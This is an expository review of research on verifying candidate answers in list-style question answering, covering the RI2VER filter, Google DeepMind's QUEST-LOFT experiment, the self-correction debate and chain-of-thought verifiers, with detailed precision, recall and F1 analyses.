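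Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, examined why a whole question is hard to check against one passage. For example, finding out which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* requires a passage about the film and another about Shirley Temple. Kumar turned each such question and its correct answer into a statement, then had a small language model estimate the probability that the evidence implies it. The estimates averaged 0.10 with one of the two necessary passages, 0.13 with one plus an irrelevant passage, and about 0.55 with both.

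Asking about one step at a time can help a lot. On questions with several steps, the same model ranked the passage needed for a later step above an irrelevant one 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With sub-questions supplied by the dataset, that rose to 84%. With sub-questions written by a 7B model, it was 64% if the 7B model had first seen one retrieved passage and 53% if it had not. Kumar filtered passages rather than candidate answers, so the study explains the mechanism better than it predicts error rates for lists.

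Intersections are easier to split than chains, because the candidate's name appears in every test. In a chain, the intermediate step is left unnamed. One of RI2VER's worked examples tests whether the candidate directed a film that Christina Hodson wrote, so the verifier still has to find out which film that might be.

*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that write research answers. Its checker breaks an answer into small, specific questions. Without this step, the checker tended to solve the whole task again and repeat the original mistakes. When it flagged an answer as wrong, it was right 87% of the time, but it accepted many wrong answers.

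### Checking the errors by hand

A human annotator with internet access reviewed 100 of the remaining false positives from each collection. The figures below are percentages.

| What the annotator found | QAMPARI | RoMQA |
|---|---|---|
| A real error | 38 | 52 |
| A correct answer missing from the gold list | 12 | 26 |
| Another name for a gold answer | 13 | 6 |
| More specific than the gold answer | 32 | 9 |
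| More general than the gold answer | 5 | 7 |

Some of the answers below the first row are debatable. "AP Statistics Exam" counted as a false positive because the gold list has only "Advanced Placement exams". "Asteroids" is a poor answer to what Annibale de Gasparis discovered, since the question expects the asteroids' names. If all these answers count as correct, the 8B list's precision on QAMPARI after filtering is roughly 74% instead of 31%. If only the missing answers and alternative names count, it is about 49%.

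Even the examples of real errors include a true answer. The reader listed 1993 as a year Arsenal won the FA Cup, based on a passage that mentions only that Arsenal played in the final. Arsenal did win it, after a replay. The verifier should have rejected the answer for lack of support, which would have removed a correct item from the list.

Most of the correct answers that the filter dropped lacked sufficient evidence (83% on QAMPARI and 73% on RoMQA). The reader had produced these from partial evidence or from memory. The verifier misjudged far fewer of the dropped answers (12% and 26%).

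Combined with the retention figures for the 8B reader, this suggests that out of every 100 correct candidates on QAMPARI, the filter lost roughly 11 for lack of evidence and 2 through misjudgement. On RoMQA it lost roughly 20 and 7. The true losses may be larger, because the audit covers only answers on the gold lists. Any correct answer missing from those lists counts as a success if the filter drops it.

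A verifier that sees only the cited passage is therefore likely to reject correct answers when a question has several conditions. The passage about Longy at Juilliard is good evidence, but only for half of the question. One extra search recovers some of these answers, but it raises F1 by only 1 to 3 points, and most of the answers that the filter still dropped lacked evidence even after that search. Requiring the first pass to cite a passage for every condition would probably help.

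Recording missing evidence separately from contrary evidence would also help. *FineVerify* (2026), a method for choosing among several answers from a search agent, has a separate "not found" verdict. Its verifier runs its own searches for each sub-question and may use the first pass's explanation only to find search terms. *CMASS* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, applies a similar rule to its gold answers, where a failed search is no reason to include or exclude a candidate. A list filter could mark candidates with missing evidence as unresolved or search again instead of deleting them.

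### Errors of retrieval and errors of judgement

A further search is useful only if the evidence is missing. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tracked whether the evidence that human annotators had relied on reached the model. They checked 293 claims with Qwen 3.5 9B. About two thirds were based on Wikipedia, and the rest were real-world claims that fact-checkers had examined. The model could label a claim as supported, refuted or undecided for lack of information, and it could also label real-world claims as having conflicting evidence.

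In the first experiment, the system searched small collections made up of the annotators' evidence. One search retrieved all the relevant evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still left undecided 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, even though the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

In 15 of these 33 cases, the model itself left the claim undecided. For example, it did not conclude that a film described as science fiction isn't a horror film, or divide two numbers to check a percentage. In the other 18, the model reached a verdict, but the program's validation rules overturned it. Five times, the model's reasoning concluded that the claim was false but its verdict field said "supported", so the program changed the verdict to undecided. A rule for claims about what someone said, triggered by reporting verbs, overturned another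 eight verdicts. It blocked a correct refutation of a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the claim contained the word "declared".

At least 19 of the 34 undecided claims were false. A list filter would have dropped those anyway, so only losing the true ones would harm the list. The study also reused claims from the system's development, so its exact rates are less reliable than the distinction between the two kinds of failure.

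Larger models did not reliably reach a verdict more often. Given identical evidence, each of ten models left between 17 and 82 of 215 supported or refuted claims undecided, and the 9B model left the fewest. However, Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence in this comparison was complete.

Another experiment used a larger search collection, either all of Wikipedia or, for each real-world claim, the full set of archived web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Of 90 errors on claims with annotated evidence, 65 involved evidence that was missing from the collection or that the search didn't find. This fits the RI2VER audit, which also used a large collection.

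On the Wikipedia claims, however, nearly all of the fall came from claims that the annotators could not settle. The system correctly left 49 of these 65 claims undecided with the small collections, but only 14 with all of Wikipedia. With the larger collection, it had pages on the same subject as the claim and usually called the claim supported or refuted. The study did not check whether those pages justified the new verdicts. If they did not, a list filter could likewise accept a candidate just because a passage is about the right subject.

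More searching recovered little of the lost accuracy. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches made almost nine model calls per claim and scored 1.5 points lower than a single search, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent can also find a page and fail to use it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), Qwen3.5's search results included about half of the relevant pages, but it opened one in only 31% of its runs and answered 29% of the questions correctly.

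### List-building agents in 2026

Newer agents search the web themselves and build lists or tables. *WideSearch*, a benchmark presented at ICLR 2026, has 200 such tasks, whose entries graders can check one by one. In tests by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search engine led in August 2026 with an F1 of 84.0% on single entries.

Lists can have missing entries as well as wrong ones. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), in which several agents fill in a shared table, reached 83.9% precision and 79.7% recall on the same benchmark. Its lead over the strongest competitor came mostly from recall, because the system tracks empty cells and sends agents to fill them. Finding every entry is harder when the list is longer. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of searching for scientific papers, the best agent found 41% of the papers when there were 5 to 25 to find,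 and 28% when there were 151 to 200.

Errors also add up across a row. *Ko-WideSearch*, a Korean benchmark, tested twenty agents and gives an example where F1 was 92.8% for single entries but 53.7% for complete rows. If a row has eight entries and errors fall at random, 92.8% accuracy per entry leaves only 55% of rows fully correct. More searching did not close the gap. Testing each property of a row separately, as RI2VER does with conditions, might catch some of these errors, but the benchmark scores whole agents, so it doesn't show how much such a check would help.

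FindAll, a commercial service from Parallel, works much like RI2VER. According to the company's documentation, it collects candidates from the web and counts each one as a match only if it meets all of the user's conditions. The results can include the rejected candidates, so a user can check them for correct ones. If too few candidates match, the documentation suggests loosening the conditions, because the system may treat "founded after 2023" as "founded within the last year".

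A verifier can also help find missing answers. In *RVR*, Qian, Chen and Choi (2026) had a model pick out the relevant passages from a first search, then added some of them to the query for a second search aimed at answers not yet found. On QAMPARI, the share of gold answers that appeared in the 100 retrieved passages rose from 66.0% to 68.7% with their best search model. The share reached only 66.8% when both rounds used the same search model, so most of the gain came from training a second one to look for missing answers. Two search agents using the same base search model, fine-tuned for the task, reached 58.1% and 61.0%. In the paper's timing comparison, the slower agent took nearly six minutes per question and RVR took under nine seconds.

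## Google DeepMind's QUEST-LOFT experiment: verification against the cited documents

RI2VER's filter mostly worked on lists full of wrong answers. Scales and colleagues tested verification on lists in which about nine out of ten answers were already right. Their verifier also judges the candidates that the first pass rejected. The experiment, published in November 2025, used two 2024 models that are now old, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

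### The questions and their gold answers

The questions come from QUEST, a 2023 collection built by combining the names of Wikipedia categories. "Iranian novels or books by Sadegh Hedayat" covers everything in either of two categories, while "Non American independent films that are from 1994" covers films that are in two categories but not in a third. Human raters checked the questions, but many are still oddly worded, such as "Finnish television and animated films", which means films that are both.

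The full QUEST collection has 325,505 Wikipedia pages. LOFT, a 2024 benchmark for models that accept very long inputs, uses 100 of the questions and reduces the collection to 328 films and books. For each, it includes only the passages that QUEST's raters had marked as relevant. The result is about 128,000 tokens long and fits in a single Gemini 1.5 prompt. Scales and colleagues joined the passages from each page, so every film or book has one document. A verifier therefore rarely needs a second page to judge a candidate, unlike in the RI2VER tests.

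The original gold answers contained many mistakes, so Scales and colleagues revised them by hand. For each question, they gathered the original gold answers and every answer their own systems had proposed. They checked each one against the collection, the full Wikipedia page and web sources such as IMDb, then rated it as a match, debatable or not a match. Debatable answers don't affect the scores. *Quest for a Heart* was removed from the Finnish films, and *Madame Bovary* became a debatable answer to "1850s social psychology books".

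The revised lists contain 208 clear matches and about 40 debatable answers. Twenty-five questions have a single correct answer, and twelve have none.

This revision raised the scores considerably. In the original LOFT study, RAG found every gold answer for 35% of the questions. When Scales and colleagues scored the same method against the revised answers, it did so for 55%, although joining the passages may account for part of the rise. A better first prompt and verification together then raised the figure by a smaller amount, to 67%.

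A second set has 28 simpler questions with one condition each, such as "Horror films" or "novels from 1991". Scales and colleagues made them by splitting up ten other QUEST questions, and used the same 328 documents. Some have long answer lists, including 37 action films and 43 films shot in the United States.

### What each pass reads and writes

The baseline is a plain prompt from the LOFT study. It contains five worked examples and asks for a list of matching documents, without reasons.

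Scales and colleagues replaced it with a prompt they call "Justified QA", which produced the record about *Roja* described earlier. The model answers in JSON, a structured text format that ordinary code can read. For each candidate, it writes the evidence and its reasoning before giving a verdict. A final field lists the candidates marked true. The prompt contains instructions and an outline of the format, but no worked examples.

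In one setting, the first pass reads the 40 documents that best match the question (RAG). In the other, it reads the whole collection.

The second pass works as in the *Roja* example, with a separate call for each candidate in the record, whether marked true or false. The verifier reads only the documents cited for that candidate, so it gets no facts that the first pass didn't have.

Some versions asked for free-form notes before the JSON record, a form of chain-of-thought. The results below are from the versions without it.

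### The same gain from opposite changes

Each cell gives the score before and after verification.

| Questions | Model | First pass reads | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 combined | Pro | 40 documents | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.79 → 0.82 |
| 100 combined | Pro | Whole collection | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.74 → 0.71 |
| 100 combined | Flash | 40 documents | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.68 → 0.70 |
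| 100 combined | Flash | Whole collection | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| 28 simple | Pro | 40 documents | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.66 → 0.65 |
| 28 simple | Pro | Whole collection | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.53 → 0.51 |

F1 rose by 0.02 in each of the first two rows, but for different reasons. With 40 documents, recall went up and precision hardly changed, so the gain came almost entirely from recovered answers. With the whole collection, precision went up by 0.05 and recall went down by 0.03, because the verifier removed false positives along with some correct answers.

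Applying the average precision and recall to all 208 correct answers gives rough counts. With 40 documents, the list gained about six right answers and lost about one wrong one. With the whole collection, it lost about ten wrong answers and six right ones.

By this estimate, the second trade would have left pooled F1 at about 0.80, whereas the recovered answers would have raised it from 0.85 to 0.87. Removing answers raises pooled F1 only if the share of them that were right is below half the current F1. About 39% of the removed answers were right, just under the threshold of about 40%. The reported gain of 0.02 with the whole collection therefore depends partly on averaging over questions.

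### How many answers there were to recover

Scales and colleagues also measured how many of the correct answers had their document cited somewhere in the first-pass record, which shows where the correct answers were lost.

Of every 100 correct answers in the setting with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 40 documents, the search found the documents for 99. The first pass cited 86 and accepted 79. After verification, 82 were on the list.

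The largest group of lost answers, 13, had the right document in the first pass's prompt, but the first pass never cited it, so a verifier can't recover them. Another seven had their documents cited but were not accepted. A verifier could recover at most these seven, equivalent to about 15 answers over the whole test. This estimate is slightly high, because the first pass may have cited a film's document as evidence about a different film.

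The net gain was three of those seven. The published averages are consistent with the verifier recovering exactly three and dropping none, but also with it recovering all seven and dropping four that the first pass had accepted.

The next table repeats the calculation for every setting. "Kept" is recall after verification divided by the share cited, which approximates the verifier's retention. "Break-even" is the retention at which recall would stay the same.

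| Setting | Cited | Accepted by first pass | After verification | Kept | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, 40 documents | 86% | 79% | 82% | 95% | 92% |
| Pro, whole collection | 76% | 74% | 71% | 93% | 97% |
| Flash, 40 documents | 76% | 68% | 70% | 92% | 89% |
| Flash, whole collection | 55% | 49% | 50% | 91% | 89% |
| Pro, simple, 40 documents | 67% | 66% | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| Pro, simple, whole collection | 53% | 53% | 51% | 96% | 100% |

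In the first two rows, the verifier kept nearly the same share of the correct candidates, 95% and 93%. With 40 documents, recall rose even though the verifier rejected 5% of the correct candidates, because the first pass had rejected more. With the whole collection, recall fell because the first pass had rejected almost none, so nearly every correct candidate the verifier rejected lowered recall.

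Verification also kept a larger share of the correct answers than RI2VER did on QAMPARI (87%). The models differ, but the documents are probably a large part of the reason. Most of the correct answers that RI2VER dropped lacked sufficient evidence, whereas in QUEST-LOFT a single document usually contains all the available evidence for an answer.

The verifier could recover more correct answers if the first pass proposed more candidates. Scales and colleagues tried versions of both prompts that explain how QUEST uses "and" and "or". The first pass then cited the documents for 89% of the correct answers instead of 86%, but recall after verification was still 82%. Probably either the extra candidates were harder to judge or the new instructions made the verifier stricter about other candidates.

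### Where verification added nothing

On the simple questions, the first pass had cited documents for 67% of the correct answers and accepted 66%, so the second pass could recover almost none. It also had few false positives to remove, because the first pass's list already had 94% precision. Most of the missing answers were never candidates. For films shot in the United States, there were 43 correct answers, too many for 40 documents to cover.

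Precision on these questions fell from 0.94 to 0.91 while recall hardly changed. Dropping a few correct answers can't explain a fall of that size, so the verifier must have accepted wrong candidates that the first pass had rejected. Sending rejected candidates to the verifier can recover correct answers, but it also creates this risk. The same thing seems to have happened with Flash and the whole collection, where precision fell from 0.92 to 0.89 and recall rose by only 0.01.

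None of these F1 changes is large enough to count as harm. The reported shares of perfectly answered simple questions are all multiples of 1/23, so the averages seem to cover 23 questions instead of 28, perhaps because the other five, such as "Novellas by Ivan Turgenev", have no correct answers in the collection.

### The first prompt mattered more

With Gemini 1.5 Pro and 40 documents, switching from the plain prompt to Justified QA raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.81 before any verification. Precision rose from 0.79 to 0.92 and recall from 0.72 to 0.79. Verification then added 0.02 to F1, for a total improvement of 0.16. With the whole collection, Justified QA added 0.08 and verification again added 0.02.

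The new prompt still needs only one call per question, but the call is longer. It differs from the plain prompt in several ways, including its instructions, the quoted evidence, the written reasoning and the lack of worked examples, so the experiment can't isolate which change helped. It was also less useful to the weaker model, Flash, which improved from 0.69 to 0.71 with 40 documents but fell from 0.57 to 0.54 with the whole collection.

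Justified QA already contains a verdict on each candidate, so the first pass includes a kind of verification. The separate call adds a gain of 0.02 to a check the model has already made. Scales and colleagues didn't run the verifier on the plain prompt's list, where about a fifth of the answers were wrong. Verification would probably have helped more there, as it did with RI2VER's noisy lists.

Google DeepMind also tested the verifier without a first pass. It judged each of the 40 retrieved documents as a candidate, which takes 40 calls per question. With a first pass, the method needs one call plus one for each candidate, and the verifier accepts an average of about two candidates per question.

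| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 40 documents | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Justified QA | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Justified QA, then verification | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Verification of all 40 documents | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Judging everything gave the best recall. It found every correct answer for 79% of the questions, against 67% for the two passes together. But about a quarter of the listed answers were wrong. Across 100 questions, the verifier judged about 3,800 wrong documents and, by a rough estimate, accepted 66 of them, or about 2%. These made up a large part of the list because only about 200 documents were right.

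Flash accepted about 6% of the wrong documents by the same estimate, and more than half of the documents on its list were wrong (precision 0.47). A first pass that uses little compute to discard the obviously unsuitable documents is therefore worth having, unless completeness matters so much that someone is willing to check the list by hand.

### The argument over self-correction

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether a language model can improve its own answers without outside help. The best-known negative result is from Huang, Chen and colleagues' *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, all old models by now, to review their answers and try again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

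Earlier studies had reported gains, and Huang and colleagues found two main reasons for the difference. In some studies, the program used the known correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. In others, the first prompt was weak. One task was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step pointed out which were missing, and coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts at the start, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8%, and the same correction step lowered coverage to 75.1%.

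QUEST-LOFT partly repeats this pattern. A better first prompt could achieve most of the improvement, as Scales and colleagues point out. Here, though, adding verification to the better prompt improved results slightly instead of making them worse.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had predicted an exception of this kind in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They concluded that no study had shown models correcting themselves through prompting alone on general tasks, and argued that the main obstacle is that models are bad at finding their own mistakes. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. Their main example was an answer that splits into parts, such as a list of politicians.

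Their evidence for this exception was Chain-of-Verification, which raised precision but also removed over a third of the correct names from its Wikidata lists. QUEST-LOFT is a better test because it meets two conditions that Kamoi and colleagues set for a fair experiment. Its first prompt is strong, and its correction step has no source that the first pass lacked. They criticise methods that search the web only when correcting, since the same search could have improved the first answer.

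The experiment doesn't meet their third condition, a comparison with other ways of using the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues give an example of why this matters. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated mathematics problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

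The experiment did not compare verification with the natural alternative for lists, which is to run the first pass several times and combine the results. Repeated runs might also find some of the 13 in 100 correct answers that a single pass missed, which verification can't do. The experiment therefore supports the claim that checking candidates separately can help, but it doesn't show that this is the best use of the extra calls.

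Later work has somewhat softened the negative view of self-correction. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning on mathematics problems. A range of open-weight models, including some without special training for long reasoning, often corrected the errors later in the same response. If something similar happens when a model writes out its reasons for each film, Justified QA may already provide part of the benefit of a second pass. That would fit the small gain from verification, though nobody has tested it on lists.

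### How much weight the 0.02 can carry

An average F1 gain of 0.02 over 100 questions is equivalent to raising the scores of two questions from 0 to 1. A question's score can rise that much when its only correct answer is recovered, and 25 of the questions have only one correct answer. Two lucky verdicts could therefore produce the whole gain. The number of perfectly answered questions rose by about as much, from 55 to 57 with 40 documents and from 42 to 45 with the whole collection.

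F1 rose by 0.02 in three of the four settings with combined questions. This is mildly reassuring, but all four settings used the same 100 questions, so they aren't independent tests. Scales and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample limits the statistical significance of their conclusions. The gain of 0.14 from the first prompt is much less likely to be due to chance.

Prompt tuning is more of a concern for that larger gain. LOFT provides only ten development questions, too few to design a prompt with, so Scales and colleagues also used results on the test questions. They avoided automatic prompt optimisation, chose the simplest wording they could, and checked informally that their conclusions held across prompt variants. Still, the plain prompt came from the earlier study, so any advantage from tuning went to the new prompts.

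The same three people designed the systems and decided which answers were correct. This probably didn't favour verification much, because each answer has one rating that applies to every system. The way they compiled the answers matters more:

- They accepted evidence from the web, while the verifier sees only a shortened Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a true answer, the verifier is right to reject it but loses recall.
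- They rated only answers from the original gold lists or from their own systems. Any correct answer missing from both is still missing, so the recall figures are probably somewhat too high.
- They excluded debatable answers from the scores. A real user would have to decide what to do with *Madame Bovary*, and the verifier's judgement in such cases has no effect on the results.

### Newer experiments on the same questions

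Nobody seems to have published a rerun of QUEST-LOFT on current models. Three studies from 2026 use the parent collection, QUEST, and two of them test how well a model judges one page at a time.

Degenhart, Timman and colleagues ran the most recent test in *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one page at a time and asked for a relevance score from 0 to 4. For each question, the pages included all the correct ones, five wrong ones that shared words with the question, and five unrelated ones. They ranked the pages by score. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.889 and Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, scored 0.751 on a measure that reaches 1 when correct pages fill the top five places.

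These results are good, but this was an easy version of the task. QUEST questions have about ten correct pages on average, so roughly half of the pages were correct, and many of the wrong ones were easy to spot. Ranking also avoids choosing a cutoff for accepting pages, which verification requires.

Search is a more serious problem. When Degenhart and colleagues searched the full collection of more than 325,000 pages, the best search models put only 42% of the correct pages in the top 100. Even a perfect first pass and a perfect verifier working from those 100 pages would miss more than half of the answers. In QUEST-LOFT, which has 328 documents, the top 40 included 99% of the correct ones.

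Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit in *OrLog*. They took the top 20 pages for each of QUEST's 1,727 test questions, and their better search model found at least one correct page for only 981. Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, then judged each page separately, and the system moved accepted pages up the ranking.

| How the system ranks the 20 pages | Questions with a correct page in first place |
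|---|---|
| Search alone | 18.2% |
| Model judges from the name only | 19.2% |
| Model judges from the Wikipedia text | 26.3% |
| Model judges each condition from the text, and a program combines the results | 30.8% |

Judging from the text added eight percentage points to the search ranking, compared with one point for judging from memory. This result comes from well over a thousand questions and is stronger evidence for giving the verifier the document than QUEST-LOFT provides, because Scales and colleagues never tested their verifier without documents.

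Splitting the question into conditions helped mainly when the question contained "or". Hoveyda and colleagues noticed that models tend to read "or" as "and", so they reject a film that meets only one condition when one is enough. In a list filter, each such mistake would drop a correct answer. The program avoids this by applying the logic itself. Splitting made almost no difference on questions that only combine conditions with "and". It made more of a difference in RI2VER, whose 8B verifier had to give a verdict without writing any reasoning.

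In QUEST-LOFT, explaining "and" and "or" in the prompt did not change F1 after verification, which stayed at 0.83 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 40 documents. Either the model seldom made the mistake this explanation was meant to prevent, or 100 questions were too few to show the benefit.

Where search is the main limit, the verifier may be more useful for finding new candidates than for filtering those already found. Qian and colleagues built a system that adds verified passages to the query and searches again. They report consistent gains on both QUEST and QAMPARI, although they trained their search models only on QAMPARI. Replacing their verifier with a perfect one improved the search considerably further, so the verifier's mistakes also prevent the system from retrieving some answers.

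## What chain-of-thought changes in the verifier

Language models often answer better when they write out their reasoning first, a practice called chain-of-thought, so it may also help a verifier. The effect depends on where the reasoning comes from. A developer can prompt or train the verifier to write its own reasoning before giving a verdict. Some systems instead give the verifier the reasoning from the first pass, so it reads an argument for the answer it has to check.

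### The verifier alone, on 371 candidates

Scales and colleagues tested their QUEST-LOFT verifier separately on 371 candidates with known labels. The correct candidates came from the gold answers, and the wrong ones were answers a model had listed in earlier runs, so they were plausible enough for a model to have accepted them once. The models were again Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, which are now old.

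The basic prompt already asks for some reasoning before the verdict, as part of the JSON record. In the chain-of-thought version, the verifier first takes notes in ordinary prose and then fills in the same record. The test therefore measures the effect of more written reasoning. Scales and colleagues also ran both versions with instructions on how QUEST uses "and" and "or".

| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Correct rejected | Wrong accepted |
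|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Basic | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 25 | 38 |
| Pro | Chain-of-thought | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 43 | 20 |
| Pro | Basic, with instructions | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 25 | 30 |
| Pro | Chain-of-thought, with instructions | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 32 | 19 |
| Flash | Basic | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 16 | 56 |
| Flash | Chain-of-thought | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 52 | 19 |
| Flash | Basic, with instructions | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 9 | 54 |
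| Flash | Chain-of-thought, with instructions | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 36 | 33 |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the rounded scores. Let C be the number of correct candidates. With the basic prompt, Pro accepts 0.89C and rejects 0.11C. At a precision of 0.84, it also accepts 0.89C × 0.16/0.84, or about 0.17C, wrong candidates, for a total of about 0.28C errors. An accuracy of 0.83 means about 63 errors in 371 verdicts, so C is about 225, which leaves about 146 wrong candidates. The revised gold lists have only 208 clear matches, so the test may include some debatable answers.

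With chain-of-thought, both verifiers became stricter but no more accurate on these candidates. Pro accepted about 18 fewer wrong candidates and rejected about 18 more correct ones. For Flash, both figures were about 36.

With chain-of-thought, Pro's false acceptance rate fell from 26% to 14%, while its false rejection rate rose from 11% to 19%. These changes roughly cancelled out in the number of correct verdicts only because about 39% of the candidates were wrong. The chain-of-thought verifier would have given more correct verdicts than the basic one if a larger share had been wrong, and fewer if a smaller share had been.

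In a similar test on 453 candidates for the simple, one-condition questions, chain-of-thought did improve Pro's accuracy, from 0.75 to 0.78. Pro accepted about 18 fewer wrong candidates and rejected only 6 more correct ones, but it still accepted more than a third of the wrong candidates. Many of these questions are about genres, which have vague boundaries.

### Strictness and instructions

Some of the extra rejections seem to come from misreading the question. When Scales and colleagues added the instructions to Pro's chain-of-thought prompt, it rejected about 32 correct candidates instead of 43 and accepted about as many wrong ones as before. One question is for "2009 Indian, or by Chetan Bhagat, novels". A verifier that reads "or" as "and" would reject a Chetan Bhagat novel from any other year, and writing more notes about each condition might make this mistake more likely.

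Flash benefited less. With the instructions, it rejected fewer correct candidates (36, down from about 52) but accepted more wrong ones (33, up from 19). It was most accurate with the instructions and no extra notes.

A prompt can also set the verifier's strictness directly. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model checks clinical claims against quotes from medical guidelines. It has to reason before giving its verdict, and if it can't decide between two verdicts, it has to choose the one that gives the claim less credit. The QUEST-LOFT prompts have no rule for doubtful cases. Adding one would make the verifier strict more predictably than asking for longer reasoning, though Scales and colleagues did not test this.

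### Why a stricter verifier lowered F1 on good lists

In the full system, the stricter verifier made the results slightly worse. With chain-of-thought in both passes and 40 documents per question, verification lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.74 on Pro and from 0.76 to 0.72 on Flash. With the whole collection in the first prompt, F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.72 on Pro and from 0.60 to 0.57 on Flash. Without chain-of-thought, verification raised F1 by 0.02 in three of these four settings.

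With chain-of-thought, the verifier kept fewer of the correct candidates. The estimated share it kept with 40 documents fell from 95% to about 86% for Pro and from 92% to 87% for Flash.

Chain-of-thought helped when the verifier had a much noisier set of candidates. When Flash judged all 40 retrieved documents without a first pass, F1 rose from 0.55 with the basic prompt to 0.74 with chain-of-thought.

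Both results follow because dropping answers raises F1 only if the fraction of dropped answers that are correct is less than half of F1. The next table gives rough net counts, based on 208 correct answers. In the first two rows, chain-of-thought verification follows a first pass. In the last two, a chain-of-thought verifier replaces a basic one, and both judge every document.

| Setting | F1 | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed | Right share of those dropped | Half of F1 |
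|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, after a first pass | 0.76 → 0.74 | 8 | 10 | 46% | 41% |
| Flash, after a first pass | 0.76 → 0.72 | 10 | 4 | 71% | 41% |
| Pro, all 40 documents | 0.77 → 0.79 | 15 | 38 | 28% | 41% |
| Flash, all 40 documents | 0.55 → 0.74 | 27 | 185 | 13% | 31% |

The last column uses F1 pooled over all questions, which differs somewhat from the reported averages. Flash's first pass left only about 13 wrong answers on its list, so stricter checking could help little. When the basic verifier judged every document, it accepted more than 200 wrong ones. The first row is close to the threshold, and its change of 0.02 over 100 questions could easily be chance, but the rise of 0.19 in the last row is far too large to be chance.

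Scales and colleagues never combined a chain-of-thought verifier with the basic first pass, so we can't tell from their experiment what it would do to the best list. In the first pass, taking notes lowered Pro's F1 from 0.81 to 0.76 and raised Flash's from 0.71 to 0.76. They conclude that models differ in how well they reason directly in JSON, and that the smaller model, Flash, benefits from writing prose first. Pro's drop from 0.83 to 0.74 after verification therefore comes partly from a worse first list and partly from a stricter verifier.

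The task-specific instructions reversed much of the decline. With chain-of-thought and the instructions in both passes, retention returned to about 94% on Pro and 92% on Flash, and F1 after verification was 0.80 and 0.78. Pro's F1 was still below the 0.83 it had reached without the notes, but it answered 62 questions perfectly instead of 57. That version might be better for someone who needs exact lists, if the five-question difference holds up in a larger test.

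Flash scored 0.79 when it judged all 40 documents with both chain-of-thought and the instructions, almost the same as Pro's 0.80. Flash, the weaker model, therefore gained most from judging documents separately with chain-of-thought and clear instructions, which took 40 calls per question.

### Training a verifier to reason

Asking a model to reason doesn't help much if it reasons badly. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a very small verifier to write its reasoning before its verdict. They started with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion parameters. To make the training examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 pairs of a claim and a document, then kept the 24,100 where its verdict matched the existing label.

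The verifiers were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Random guessing scores 50%, however many of the claims are supported. The test had 29,300 claims from nine datasets.

| Verifier | Writes reasoning first | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no further training | No | 55.7 |
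| Gemma 3 1B, chain-of-thought prompt only | Yes | 51.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on verdicts only | No | 57.5 |
| ThinknCheck, trained on reasoning and verdicts | Yes | 78.1 |
| AlignScore, 355 million parameters | No | 70.4 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | No | 77.4 |

A chain-of-thought prompt reduced the small model's performance to near chance. After training on reasoning, the model slightly outscored MiniCheck, a specialised verifier seven times its size, and the 2024 models GPT-4o (75.9) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (77.2).

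The gap of about 20 points between training with and without reasoning probably overstates what the reasoning contributes. The version trained only on verdicts scored 57.5, which is poor for a trained verifier, since AlignScore scored 70.4 with about a third as many parameters and no written reasoning. On a separate test of scientific claims, the verdict-only version scored 21.7, which is far below guessing. A lack of reasoning alone wouldn't explain that score. The model may often have reversed its verdicts or given no usable ones.

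MiniCheck's score also shows that a verifier can do well without writing reasoning. MiniCheck was at a disadvantage in the comparison because its developers trained it on synthetic data, while ThinknCheck's training examples came from the same nine datasets as the test. ThinknCheck's better result on the scientific claims (64.7 against 50.0) is stronger evidence that its training carries over to new material.

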